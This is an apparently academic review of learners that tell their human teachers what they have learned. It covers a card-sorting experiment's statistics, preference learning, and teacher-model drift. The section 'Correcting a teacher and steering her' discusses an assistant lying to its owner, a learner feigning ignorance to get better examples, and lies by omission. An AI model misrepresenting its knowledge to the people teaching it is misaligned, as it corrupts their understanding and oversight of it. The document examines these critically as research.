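The learner could fully correct its teacher's beliefs about what it knows by reading out the probability it assigns to each of the 24 rules, but a teacher would not want to listen to them all. Thellman and de Graaf (2023) note in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that people do not want a full account of every belief, goal and rejected action a system has tracked.

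Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, makes the same point about robots that explain their plans, using the example of a search-and-rescue robot working for a remote commander. Both start with the same map, but the robot finds that fallen debris has blocked the shortest route. Its whole updated map would be a lot of data to transmit and, more importantly, hard for a person to take in. So the robot looks for the smallest change to the commander's understanding that would make its detour seem sensible, and reports only that the shortest path is blocked.

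Callaghan and colleagues similarly limit what the learner says. Each statement covers only one component of the rule, so that the teacher has a manageable amount to work out. Giving both kinds of statement every round would take the teacher extra mental effort, so the learner adds an understanding statement only when that statement's score exceeds a threshold, which represents the burden of speaking. They say they chose the threshold empirically, but they don't give its value.

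The choice has consequences. In the two-rule game, the score for "bin 1 is for reds" rises with every red diamond:

| Red diamonds played | Probability that the teacher is biased | Belief she attributes to the learner | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the learner speaks after the first card, when there is still a one-in-five chance that the teacher has made no mistake. With 0.1 it waits for the second card, and with 0.2 for the third, while the teacher uses up turns on cards that teach it nothing. Above 0.25, it never speaks. A threshold that works for one game may also be wrong for another, because a longer list of possible rules divides the learner's belief among more rules and lowers the scores.

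The score measures how wrong the teacher is, but not how much correcting her would improve her next card. The learner can estimate that improvement. In the last section's example, a biased teacher played a red diamond with a probability of 0.8 and an unbiased one with a probability of 0.2. If any other card they play settles the rule, giving the learner 1 bit, then the biased teacher's next card gives 0.2 bits on average and the unbiased teacher's gives 0.8. A remark that cured the bias would therefore add 0.6 bits, or 0.56 after allowing for the chance that she isn't biased. If the candidates include a habitual teacher, the probability of bias falls to 0.48 and the expected benefit to 0.29 bits, because a habitual teacher already knows what the remark would tell her and won't change her habit.

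A designer could weigh these bits against the effort of reading one more sentence, which would be easier to justify than a threshold set by hand. But the learner would have to predict how the teacher would react to each remark, a planning step that Callaghan and colleagues leave out. Mirenzi and Admoni cite a 2020 paper on this kind of planning by Gmytrasiewicz, who helped devise the I-POMDP. They cite it for treating communication as an action that changes beliefs and is chosen by planning. Mirenzi and Admoni's own learner has no threshold and makes a statement at the start of every turn or round.

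No threshold helps if the learner lacks the concept it needs to mention. A card-sorting learner that cannot see fill has no belief about fill, so it finds no gap there and keeps discussing color and shape, even though the teacher should give up. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* includes simulated learners that are missing one feature of the task. In those simulations, feedback helped the teacher choose better examples when the learner could learn the task, and helped the teacher recognize when the learner could not.

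### What people think a robot believes about them

An understanding statement tells the teacher what she seems to be thinking. Her reaction may depend on whether she believes a robot can have beliefs about her mind. In an online experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video of a person trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot. A ball was under one of two cups, and the person distracted Pepper and moved the ball while the robot was looking away.

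In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024), a person moved a ball twice, and 19% of the participants predicted that the robot could still find it. The researchers took this to mean that these participants implicitly credited the robot with a belief about the person's intention to deceive it. But the evidence is indirect, because participants who thought the robot could hear the cups move might have made the same prediction.

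Participants then played a game in which a virtual version of the robot proposed ways of sharing resources. Those who had credited it with the second-order belief were less willing to accept its unfair offers. When asked directly, however, they rated its second-order reasoning no differently from other participants. Seeing the robot correctly identify where the ball was changed people's ratings but not how they played.

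If teaching works similarly, a learner that says "It seems like you want me to know…" could impress its teacher without changing which cards she plays. But the result is about unfair offers, so it is weak evidence about teaching. Even a teacher who thinks the first half of the learner's remark is a stock phrase can use the second half, "it could still be for diamonds", because she can act on it without any opinion about the robot's mind.

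Thellman and de Graaf are more concerned about people who expect too much of robots. They argue that robots generally act on beliefs about their surroundings and have no working theory of mind, so a person who assumes otherwise will misread them. A second-order learner does have one, but it is narrow. The card-sorting learner, for example, considers only two biases. Its remarks may correct a teacher's beliefs about what it knows but mislead her about how it learns. After hearing it guess her intentions correctly several times, she may think that it understands her in general and stop spelling things out, for instance by leaving out the green cards because it "knows what she means".

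### Correcting a teacher and steering her

Callaghan and colleagues say openly that the feedback is meant to influence what the teacher believes and what she does next. Any correction does this, so the learner's influence is not objectionable in itself, and where it leads matters more.

Kambhampati distinguishes explanations from white lies by how they change the person's model of the agent. An explanation brings that model closer to the agent's actual model, while a white lie brings it closer to some other model that suits the agent's purpose. He gives the example of a personal assistant that lies to its owner to make him eat healthily. The assistant needs to know what its owner thinks both to lie in this way and to explain itself well, so a robot with a good second-order model is better equipped to do either.

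A learner could have the same incentive. Suppose it is 80% sure that bin 1 is for reds. It might get the clearest card by saying that it has no idea what goes in bin 1, because the teacher would then go back to basics. Her next card would probably be excellent, but she would think the learner was slow and choose later cards for one that knew less. Over many lessons, the lie would bring back the wasted effort that understanding statements are supposed to prevent, though a game of four cards might end before the learner was any worse off.

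Mirenzi and Admoni rule out this kind of lie by forbidding their learner to make any statement that would exclude something it still considers possible. They prove that, under idealized conditions, such a statement can only bring the teacher's model closer to the learner's belief or leave it where it was. The proof assumes that the teacher takes the statement literally. A teacher who wonders why the learner mentioned the mug might read more into it and be misled by a true statement.

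The card-sorting learner has no such rule in its score, which measures how wrong the teacher is before the remark rather than how wrong she will be afterward. Its remarks are honest because the phrases "I know" and "I'm unsure if" follow from its actual belief. But it has no reason to leave a useful mistake uncorrected, since it scores the teacher's error whether or not that error hurts its learning. A learner that spoke only when this would improve the next card, as in the calculation with bits, would not correct an error that was making the teacher teach more carefully.

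Keeping quiet can mislead. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reserves the word "lies" for cases when an agent communicates something it knows to be false. But it suggests that a minimal explanation may be a lie by omission, because it may rely on the person's false beliefs to stay short. A learner that mentions one feature at a time will often leave another of the teacher's mistakes uncorrected. This is easy to defend if the learner chose the feature to save the teacher effort and will correct the other mistake later. It is harder to defend if the learner ignored the other mistake because that mistake was convenient.

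Thellman and de Graaf describe a related distinction, from research on how people explain themselves, between audience design and impression management. In audience design, a speaker adapts an explanation to what the listener knows and wants to know, while in impression management the speaker also wants to affect how the listener sees and judges them. The 2025 proposal by Callaghan and colleagues contains some of each, since the robot chooses feedback to convince a doubtful teacher that it is a rational learner, which is an accurate impression if the robot does learn rationally.

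A learner can also influence how people teach without changing what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell and Knox, 2025) describes an attempt to do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a program infers what people want from their choices between pairs of behaviors. The program has to assume a model of how people choose, and it learns the wrong thing if they choose differently. The researchers tried showing people the quantities that the model uses, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question. Each intervention made people's choices fit at least one model better.

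In the card game, the learner can safely say what it thinks the teacher wants it to know, because the teacher knows the rule and a remark from the learner cannot change it. At the dinner table, the robot's remarks can influence the teacher's preferences. If it says "It seems like you want me to know the mug goes on the left" to somebody who has never thought about where mugs go, that person may agree, and the robot will record a preference that it suggested itself. Saying "I'm unsure if the mug goes on the left" still mentions the left, but it doesn't tell the teacher what she wants.

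## An experiment with human teachers and a card-sorting learner

To find out whether such remarks improve teaching, Callaghan and colleagues ran an in-person experiment with the two-bin card game. They recruited 35 adults from their university's volunteer pool, who taught a virtual learner by placing cards in bins on a screen. The researchers excluded two people because the software malfunctioned and three because they had not understood the teaching task. Excluding people who misunderstand the task is normal practice, but they may be the teachers a learner most needs to correct. The remaining 30 participants had an average age of 26, and 20 had at least a bachelor's degree.

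After a tutorial and a little practice with a ToM-0 learner, each participant taught three learners, one per session. Callaghan and colleagues used every possible order of the three so that participants' improvement at the game would not favor any one learner. They predicted that people would teach the ToM-2 learner more efficiently, play more informative cards after its two-part remarks, and feel more confident with it.

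Participants earned an extra dollar if they ended a session as soon as the learner knew the rule, and less for every card they played after that. The bonus rewarded stopping on time rather than teaching the rule in few cards, although Callaghan and colleagues describe it as an incentive to teach as efficiently as possible. Someone who took 20 cards to teach the rule and stopped at once earned the full dollar, while someone who taught it in four and played two more to be safe did not. The bonus therefore gave people a reason to keep track of what every learner knew, including the two learners that gave them less help in doing so.

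### Giving every learner a second sentence

A ToM-0 learner has no model of the teacher, so it cannot add an understanding statement when she is mistaken. If it had made only one statement per turn, any advantage for the ToM-2 learner could have come simply from saying more. Callaghan and colleagues therefore let both baseline learners make two confidence statements on some turns:

| Learner | What it says when it makes two statements | When it makes two statements |
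| --- | --- | --- |
| ToM-2 | An understanding statement and a confidence statement | When its model detects a mistaken belief |
| ToM-0 | Two confidence statements | When the ToM-2 model would have made two |
| ToM-0 Random | Two confidence statements | At random |

The learner labeled ToM-0 is a hybrid, because a second-order model determines when it says more but not what it says. ToM-2 follows the same timing rule as ToM-0, so a difference between them after two statements should come from the content. ToM-0 Random makes the same kinds of statement as ToM-0, so a difference between those two should come from the timing.

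The experiment had no learner that made only one statement per turn, so it can show whether an understanding statement is more useful than a second confidence statement, but not whether the extra statement is worth the teacher's time.

### Scoring a card against the best one available

The main measure was relative information gain, which is the information a card gives the learner divided by the most any card could have given at that moment. Suppose the rule sends red to bin 1 and blue to bin 2, and the teacher has just put a red card in bin 1. A learner that only eliminates rules the cards contradict has 16 rules left. The best second card is a green one in bin 1 with a different fill, number and shape, which leaves eight rules and gives 1 bit. A blue card in bin 2 that otherwise matches the first card gives 0.83 bits, so it scores 83%. A blue card that differs in every feature scores 42%,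 and a copy of the first card scores zero.

This lets the researchers compare cards from different stages of a session, but a higher score doesn't always mean more information. Any first card scores 100%, because all first cards give the same 0.58 bits. The matched blue card gives the learner more information than that but scores lower. Once the learner knows the rule, even the best card gives no information and the ratio can't be calculated, so the researchers had to count any later cards separately.

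They first tested whether the three learners differed overall on each measure, then compared them in pairs. They give t values for the pairs but no effect sizes, so the table adds the effect size d_z, which is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. It can be calculated by dividing t by the square root of the number of participants (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*).

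| Measure | All three learners | ToM-2 against ToM-0 | ToM-2 against ToM-0 Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative information gain after one statement | F = 7.163, p < 0.002 | No significant difference reported | t = 3.851, p < 0.0006, d_z = 0.70 |
| Relative information gain after two statements | F = 7.888, p < 0.0009 | t = 3.315, p < 0.0025, d_z = 0.61 | t = 3.199, p < 0.003, d_z = 0.58 |
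| Cards placed in the session | F = 2.614, p < 0.082 | t = 2.108, p < 0.044, d_z = 0.38 | No significant difference reported |
| Attempts to end the session | F = 2.394, p about 0.10 | t = 1.919, p < 0.065, d_z = 0.35 | No significant difference reported |

### Better cards after an understanding statement

The best evidence for second-order feedback is the comparison between ToM-2 and ToM-0 after two statements. Both learners used the same model to decide when to say more, and people played more informative cards when one of the two statements was an understanding statement. Lakens describes how to express an effect size as a probability. If the differences between people are roughly normally distributed, a d_z of 0.61 means about 73% of teachers would do better with the ToM-2 learner and 27% with ToM-0.

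It is less clear which part of the remark helped. When the learner says that the teacher seems to mean shape, though fill is still possible, it shows her what it thinks she is teaching, but it also contrasts two possibilities. A learner with no model of its teacher could offer the same contrast by naming the two classes it finds most probable. The ToM-0 learner made two confidence statements, but they did not have to form such a contrast. Separating the two explanations would require a new baseline learner that always contrasts its two most probable classes.

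The result also does not show that the learner was right about its teachers. The overall test has 58 degrees of freedom, as expected if all 30 participants contributed data for all three learners (29 × 2). Unless the researchers filled in missing values, the ToM-2 learner must have made an understanding statement to every participant at least once. Perhaps all 30 had misjudged it at some point, or perhaps it sometimes corrected people who had made no mistake, as it seems to have done with an unbiased teacher in simulation. Participants rated how confident they were that they understood what the learner knew, but Callaghan and colleagues do not report comparing participants' beliefs about the learner's knowledge with what it actually knew.

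### Timing is harder to isolate

After the learner had made one confidence statement, people played less informative cards with ToM-0 Random than with either of the other learners. The difference from ToM-0 was significant (t = 2.358, p < 0.025, d_z = 0.43). Because all three learners had made the same number of statements, Callaghan and colleagues attribute the difference to the timing of the statement. They think teachers benefit when the learner adapts the form of its feedback to whether it has detected a mistaken belief.

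A simpler explanation is that the ToM-2 model chooses a single statement when the teacher seems to be on track, and a teacher who is on track will probably play a good card next whatever the learner says. Suppose the learner's remarks have no effect, and teachers are on track half the time, when their cards score 80%, and off track the other half, when their cards score 40%. The cards that follow single statements will average 80% if the learner makes those statements only to teachers who are on track, and 60% if it makes them at random. The experiment would therefore show a difference even though the timing of the statements had no effect.

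A good score is also easier to get early in the session. In the example above, a teacher who chose her second card and its bin at random from the placements the rule allows would average about 55%. Later, when the only rules left are "red and blue" and "red and green", only a green card in bin 1 distinguishes them, and a random placement would average 25%.

Callaghan and colleagues recognized that timing could distort the comparison after two statements. The ToM-2 learner needs to see several cards before it can detect a bias, so it starts making two statements later, when fewer cards are highly informative. ToM-0 Random could make two statements from the start. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged the step at which ToM-0 and ToM-2 first made two statements, rounded it up to 3, and excluded ToM-0 Random's data from before step 3.

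The cutoff is a reasonable response to a real bias, but the researchers chose it from the data, applied it to only one condition and do not report the result without it. A reader can't tell whether a cutoff of 2 or 4 would have changed the comparison with ToM-0 Random. The pairwise comparison between ToM-2 and ToM-0 used no cutoff, so this problem doesn't affect it.

They made no such adjustment after one statement, where the bias is in the opposite direction. If the ToM-2 model tends to reserve two statements for later, more of its single statements come early, when good scores are easy to get. This favors ToM-2 and ToM-0 over ToM-0 Random, so the evidence that timing helps is weaker than it appears from the p-values.

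In their discussion, Callaghan and colleagues say that the ToM-2 learner led to more informative teaching than either baseline, both after one statement and after two. Their tests support this after two statements, but after one they report a significant advantage only over ToM-0 Random. This is unsurprising, since ToM-2 and ToM-0 behave identically when they make a single statement.

### Fewer cards, perhaps

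Relative information gain can rise without reducing the number of cards people play, because it is a ratio, not a number of bits, and because the card count also includes cards played after the learner knew the rule. Giving the learner more bits per card does reduce the number it needs. A learner that starts with 24 equally likely rules needs log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits, to identify one, which takes about nine cards at an average of 0.5 bits per card and about eight at 0.6.

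Participants placed fewer cards with ToM-2 than with ToM-0 (p < 0.044). However, the overall test of the three learners was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p < 0.082), and ToM-2 did not differ significantly from ToM-0 Random. Callaghan and colleagues call the overall result marginally significant and conclude that the ToM-2 learner "tends to" lead people to finish sooner. This slightly overstates the evidence, but the result is worth testing again with more people.

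They also describe no correction for making several comparisons, each of which is another chance to find a difference by luck. A significant overall test gives the pairwise tests some protection, but the card count doesn't have that protection. Multiplying its p-value by three, for the three possible pairs, gives 0.13. (Mirenzi and Admoni used a similar correction in their own later experiment.) The main results are more reliable. The study has about 14 overall tests, counting all its measures and ratings, so a strict threshold would be 0.05 divided by 14, or 0.0036. Relative information gain after one and after two statements meets this threshold, and so does the rating of how useful the feedback was.

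The number of attempts to end the session measures how often people wrongly thought the learner knew the rule. Participants made fewer attempts with ToM-2 than with ToM-0, but the difference was again only marginal. Some attempts may also have been guesses, because the study describes a penalty for stopping late but none for trying to stop early. Participants could have tried to stop just to check whether the learner was ready, without necessarily believing that it was.

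### Where the learners did not differ

Callaghan and colleagues also found no significant difference in three other measures of efficiency:

- the number of cards people played after the learner already knew the rule
- how long they thought about each card
- how long the session took

The number of excess cards matters most for the idea behind the learner. Understanding statements are supposed to stop teachers from going over what the learner has already mastered, and excess cards were the most direct measure of this at the end of a session. The bonus may have hidden a difference, because it paid people to avoid these cards with every learner. The wording of the statements may also have contributed, because it suits a teacher who is about to stop too early better than one who has carried on too long.

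Only the usefulness ratings differed significantly. The table shows the averages. Callaghan and colleagues do not give the range of the scale, so it is hard to say how large a half-point difference is.

| Rating | ToM-2 | ToM-0 | ToM-0 Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness of the feedback | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Relevance of the feedback | 3.17 | 3.03 | 2.90 |
| Confidence in having understood what the learner knew | 2.90 | 2.45 | 2.66 |
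| Confidence, after each remark, that it was learning | 2.45 | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Confidence, when ending a session, that it knew the rule | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in one's own teaching | 2.83 | 2.69 | 2.90 |

The ToM-2 learner's lead in usefulness was significant against each baseline (p < 0.005 for both), with a d_z of 0.56. The researchers listed relevance but not usefulness among their planned measures. This may be an oversight, but it leaves unclear whether they originally intended to treat usefulness as a main outcome.

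The results did not support the prediction that people would feel more confident with the ToM-2 learner. It had the highest average on two of the four confidence ratings, and a baseline had the highest on the other two. Participants also did not find it significantly more pleasant or easier to teach. Many wrote that the three learners were equally easy to teach, or that they could not tell them apart. Others found some sessions easier because they had worked out how to teach by then, regardless of which learner they had.

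With 30 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that a simple comparison in which everyone tries both conditions needs more than 50 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. With 30 participants, the chance is about 56%. Even if two learners had the same average session length, the 95% confidence interval would include effects of up to about 0.37 in either direction, almost as large as the difference in the number of cards.

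Callaghan and colleagues also suggest that the task was too simple to reveal a difference. Participants often found a good enough way to teach regardless of the learner, and the three learners' remarks were similar enough to obscure any differences. This explanation is plausible because four cards can be enough to finish the game, and the researchers recommend a harder task. But a null result in an easy task is not evidence that a difference will appear in a harder one. A harder task might give the learner more mistakes to correct, or it might produce kinds of mistakes that the learner's model doesn't cover.

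### Teaching better without noticing

Callaghan and colleagues conclude from the better cards and the unchanged ratings that people tend to teach a ToM-2 learner better but are not necessarily aware of it. They suggest that any awareness is "subconscious at most".

Psychologists have made similar claims about unconscious learning, with the same weakness. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies of a visual search task. People look for a T among several Ls and become faster at finding it in repeated arrangements. They then take a test of whether they recognize those arrangements. If they don't score significantly better than chance, researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious.

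Of the 181 awareness tests in the review, 78.5% found no significant awareness. But in many of these, participants still did slightly better than chance, and when Vadillo and colleagues combined the 96 results with enough information, they found an average effect of 0.31. The effect was smaller but still present (0.16) when they removed every result that was significant by itself. Most of the experiments were too small to detect an effect of 0.31, which an experiment with 30 people would detect only a little over a third of the time.

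The card-game study provides less evidence about awareness than those experiments, because its ratings did not test awareness directly. Callaghan and colleagues do not describe asking participants whether they had chosen better cards with one learner than another. A participant could notice that a remark helped her choose a card and still find the session no more pleasant. Participants also rated the ToM-2 learner's feedback as more useful, which suggests that they noticed something. It is therefore a conjecture that participants taught better without noticing, and a direct question at the end of each session could test it.

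### What this means for the teaching burden

The 2026 experiment differs in several ways from the one Callaghan and colleagues planned in 2025. They planned to vary the complexity of the rules, but every rule in the 2026 game has the same form. They also planned to count the rounds a robot needed to learn the rule. The researchers do not report this number in the 2026 study, though subtracting the excess cards from the total would give it. The plan also included the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, which the published study does not list among its measures.

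The experiment did not test whether second-order feedback makes teaching less mentally demanding. Ratings of pleasantness and ease are related to effort but don't measure it, since a teacher can enjoy a demanding session. Deliberation time doesn't measure effort either. Teachers may have spent the same time on each card while thinking harder, or the ToM-2 learner's remarks may have taken longer to read but made the next card quicker to choose.

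For the other parts of the burden, the study found weak evidence of fewer steps and no sign that teaching took less time. In their own paper, Mirenzi and Admoni say only that statements based on a model of the teacher's possible biases elicit more informative teaching. The evidence supports no more than that, and it comes from a learner on a screen. With a physical robot, people would also judge what it had learned from how it moved, and they might give its remarks less weight.

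More informative teaching could even take more effort. To use an understanding statement, the teacher has to read a longer sentence, compare it with what she meant by her last card, and look for a card that confirms or rules out the possibility she had overlooked. A teacher who ignores the statement and plays another red card has an easier turn.

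## Keeping several teachers up to date about one learner

The teachers in the card game saw every lesson but misjudged what the learner made of it. Monday's teacher in the table-setting household wasn't there on Thursday, so she will be wrong about the mug even if she understands perfectly how the robot learns. Mirenzi and Admoni study this kind of mistake in a paper due to appear at AAMAS 2027, a conference on multi-agent systems. They use the term "teacher-model drift" for the gap between what the learner believes and what the teacher thinks it believes. Their learner narrows the gap with understanding statements, as in the card game, but each statement is a pair of table arrangements instead of a sentence.

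Other researchers study how a learner should choose which teachers to trust. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* models teachers who differ in rationality, expertise and cost, and has the learner decide whom to ask and when. Mirenzi and Admoni instead simulate teachers who are equally capable and want the same table, and who differ only in which lessons they attended.

### Learning a reward from pairs

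In preference learning, a robot infers what someone wants from comparisons. It sees two behaviors or arrangements with one marked as better, and shifts its belief toward the rewards that would explain the choice. In the usual setup, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, also use, the robot describes each option by a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

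reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights. Suppose the only two features are how close the mug is to the plate and how straight the fork is, and the teacher's weights for them are 0.8 and 0.6. An arrangement that scores 1 for the mug and 0 for the fork has a reward of 0.8, and one with the scores reversed has a reward of 0.6. If she marks the first as better, the robot learns that the mug's weight is at least as large as the fork's, which rules out half of the possible weights.

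Doubling both weights would not change any of the teacher's choices, so only their proportions matter. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore treat each possible reward as a direction. With two features, these directions form a circle, and with d features they form the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. Each pair of options defines a cut through the center, and the learner keeps the side that agrees with the teacher's choice.

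Bıyık and colleagues model people as noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to e^reward. With rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the teacher would pick the better arrangement only 55% of the time. They give the example of a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 meters per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 divides the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. They value a question like this:

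information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

For 4.9 against 5.1, both terms are close to 1 bit, so the robot learns almost nothing. The best questions are ones whose answer the robot can't predict and the person can give easily.

### One bit per question

The same formula limits how much a learner can gain by asking. If the learner thinks the person will choose the first option with probability p, its uncertainty about the answer is:

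−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is at most 1 bit, and only when p is 0.5. Any uncertainty on the person's side lowers the gain further. Choosing questions more cleverly can't exceed this limit, because the learner doesn't know the answer when it asks.

The teacher knows what the learner has to find. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) show how much this helps when a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold are negative examples and numbers above it are positive. To find the threshold to within 0.001, the learner needs about 1,000 random examples, or about ten questions of its own, each of which halves the remaining range. A teacher needs only two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above. If the threshold is 0.3, a negative example at 0.2995 gives the learner about 0.5 bits of information. A positive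 example at 0.3005 then narrows the range to 0.001, which gives about 9.5 bits.

Mirenzi and Admoni illustrate the same advantage on a circle, and the angles here reproduce their figures. Suppose earlier pairs have narrowed the learner's belief to the half-circle from 0° to 180°, and the true reward is just below 45°. The learner's best question cuts the half-circle at 90° and gives 1 bit. The teacher can choose a pair that cuts it at 45°, which leaves a quarter of it and gives 2 bits. If the true reward were equally likely to be anywhere on the half-circle, the teacher's best pair would give at least 1 bit and about 2.4 bits on average.

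To choose that pair, the teacher needs to know that the learner's belief runs from 0° to 180°. If the learner has already narrowed it to between 0° and 45°, the pair teaches it nothing. A learner that asks its own questions avoids this mistake because it chooses them using its actual belief. It can learn at most 1 bit per question on average, but drift can't affect it.

### Bits and aim

Bits measure how much of the learner's belief a pair removes, but not how wrong the removed part was. To measure progress, Mirenzi and Admoni use alignment, the average agreement between the true reward and all the rewards the learner still considers. Perfect agreement scores 1, and reward directions at right angles score 0. The average covers the whole belief because a learner can have the right best guess and still be very unsure of it.

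Each pair then changes the alignment by:

gain in alignment = (2^bits − 1) × aim

The aim is the alignment of the whole belief minus the alignment of the part the pair removes. A pair worth 1 bit multiplies the aim by 1, and one worth 2 bits multiplies it by 3.

At the start of a session, every direction is equally likely, so any slice through the center removes exactly half of the sphere. Even a perfect teacher can deliver only 1 bit with her first pair, but its aim still matters. According to an earlier version of the paper, with 20 features, a question chosen without knowing the true reward is almost at right angles to it, with an average agreement of about 0.18, while a pair chosen by the teacher has an agreement of about 0.71. Her first pair raises the learner's alignment by roughly 0.13, compared with 0.03 for the learner's own first question. This advantage grows with the square root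 of the number of features, but it applies only to the early rounds, while the learner knows very little.

The simulated teacher finds pairs by guessing other rewards that the learner might still believe in. For each one, she considers a pair that separates it from the true reward, and she picks the pair that would remove the most from her model of the learner. With many features, random guesses rarely turn up the best pair, so the program also tries the directions in which the learner's belief is most spread out. It scores pairs only by bits, which add up from round to round, unlike alignment. Late in a session, a pair can lower alignment if it keeps the true reward but removes others close to it.

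### A ledger of drift

With a few simplifying assumptions, drift can also be counted in bits. Suppose that every reward is equally likely at the start and the teachers never mark the wrong option. The learner's belief then covers the region of the sphere that fits every pair it has seen. The teacher's model covers the region that fits every pair she has taught and every statement she has heard. She knows of fewer constraints than the learner does, so her region contains the learner's, and the drift is:

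drift = log₂ (size of the teacher's region ÷ size of the learner's region)

The drift is zero if a teacher knows exactly which rewards the learner is still considering, and 2 bits if she thinks it is considering four times as many as it is.

Mirenzi and Admoni prove that every event changes the drift by an exact amount, like an entry in a ledger:

- A pair from another teacher, which she doesn't see, shrinks only the learner's region. Drift rises by the number of bits the pair gave the learner.
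- An understanding statement that agrees with the learner's belief shrinks only her region. Drift falls by the number of bits it removes from her model.
- A pair that she teaches herself shrinks both regions. If she expects it to give 2 bits and it gives only 0.5, drift falls by the 1.5 bits she wasted.

The last entry means that repeating a lesson brings a stale teacher up to date, though it uses up one of her turns. She taught the lesson herself, so she now knows that the learner has learned it. Drift can't fall below zero, so a pair can't waste more bits than the drift that existed before it.

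On the half-circle, suppose one teacher shows the learner the pair that cuts at 45° while another teacher is away. The learner's belief then runs from 0° to 45°, while the absent teacher's model of it still runs from 0° to 180°, so the drift is 2 bits. When she returns, her model picks the pair the learner has just seen as the best one to show. She shows it, expecting the learner to gain 2 bits, but the learner gains nothing. The drift drops to zero, but she could have used the turn to show something new.

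Drift builds up quickly in a larger group. If four people take turns and each teaches one pair worth 1 bit, each person has 3 bits of drift by their next turn.

### What it believes, or what she missed

A teacher who suspects that her knowledge of the learner is out of date can test the learner. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a student to predict the answer to a new example and infers from the reply how the student learns. Testing takes effort, and the teacher must first realize that her knowledge might be out of date. With understanding statements, the learner starts the correction instead. Mirenzi and Admoni compare two ways of choosing these statements.

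To make a mean statement, the learner averages its belief and shows a pair of arrangements that points in the average direction. The teacher then drops from her model every reward more than 90° from that direction. The learner makes the same statement to every teacher because the formula doesn't depend on what the teacher already knows.

The statement a ToM-2 learner makes depends on who is teaching. From the statements that agree with its own belief, the learner picks the one that removes the most bits from its estimate of that teacher's model. Under the ledger, drift falls by exactly that number of bits. For example, Monday's teacher would see a pair about the mug, and Thursday's teacher might see one about the forks.

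The ToM-2 statement helps the teacher who missed the 45° pair more than the mean statement does. The learner's belief, from 0° to 45°, has an average direction of 22.5°. The mean statement keeps everything within 90° of that average, so her model stops at 112.5° instead of 180°. This shrinks it to five-eighths of its size and closes −log₂(5/8), or 0.68 bits, of the 2-bit gap between her model and the learner's belief. The ToM-2 statement closes the whole gap by cutting her model at 45°, which is as far as the learner can go without contradicting its own belief.

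| Statement she hears | Her model afterward | Drift left | Her next pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0° to 180° | 2 bits | Repeats the lesson she missed |
| Mean | 0° to 112.5° | 1.32 bits | Repeats the lesson she missed |
| ToM-2 | 0° to 45° | 0 bits | Teaches something new |

In this example, the mean statement removes a third of the drift but doesn't prevent the wasted turn, because the 45° cut is still the best pair according to her model. Mean statements do even worse later in a session, once everyone's beliefs have narrowed. Suppose the learner's belief runs from 0° to 15° and her model from 0° to 60°. The drift is again 2 bits, but the mean statement excludes only rewards beyond 97.5°, which she had already ruled out, so it removes none of the drift. A ToM-2 statement can still remove both bits.

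In these examples, a single ToM-2 statement closed the whole gap between the teacher's model and the learner's belief because it could repeat the one lesson the teacher had missed. If she has missed several, one statement may not be enough. For example, if the learner's belief runs from 45° to 90° and her model of it runs from 0° to 180°, one statement can trim only one side. The best statement cuts at 90°, which closes 1 bit of the 2-bit gap and leaves the other bit for a second statement.

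### Four simulated teachers

Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers taking turns with one learner, in 50 trials with 10 to 30 features. They counted the rounds the learner needed to reach an alignment of 0.8. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, because the share of the sphere of possible rewards that lies close to the true reward shrinks with every feature added. At that alignment, each extra feature multiplies the share by about 0.6, so the learner needs at least another 0.74 bits to find it.

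| Who chooses the pairs | Rounds per feature | Rounds for 20 features, at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learner | 1.6 | 32 |
| A teacher who always knows the learner's belief | 0.8 | 16 |
| Four teachers, no statements | 1.1 | 22 |
| Four teachers, ToM-2 statements | 0.95 | 19 |

A teacher with perfect knowledge of the learner halved the number of rounds. Drift reduced that saving by about three-eighths, and ToM-2 statements recovered half of the loss. Most of the benefit came from letting teachers choose the pairs, because even four teachers who told each other nothing and heard nothing from the learner needed about a third fewer rounds than a learner asking its own questions.

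Mean statements stopped helping once there were 20 or more features. The half-circle examples suggest why. A mean statement can remove only rewards more than 90° from the learner's average. With more features, the angles between that average and the rewards in a teacher's model cluster more tightly around their typical value, so once the model has narrowed even moderately, hardly any of its rewards lie beyond 90°.

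The earlier version of the paper also varied the number of ToM-2 statements per turn, from one to six. Each increase reduced the error in the teachers' models and brought the learner's alignment closer to what it reached with a perfectly informed teacher, though a few statements recovered most of the loss. Mirenzi and Admoni note there that each statement interrupts the teacher and adds to her workload. The simulation counts only rounds of teaching, so it leaves out the time spent on statements. If looking at a statement took as much time as teaching a pair, one statement per round would wipe out a saving of three rounds in 22.

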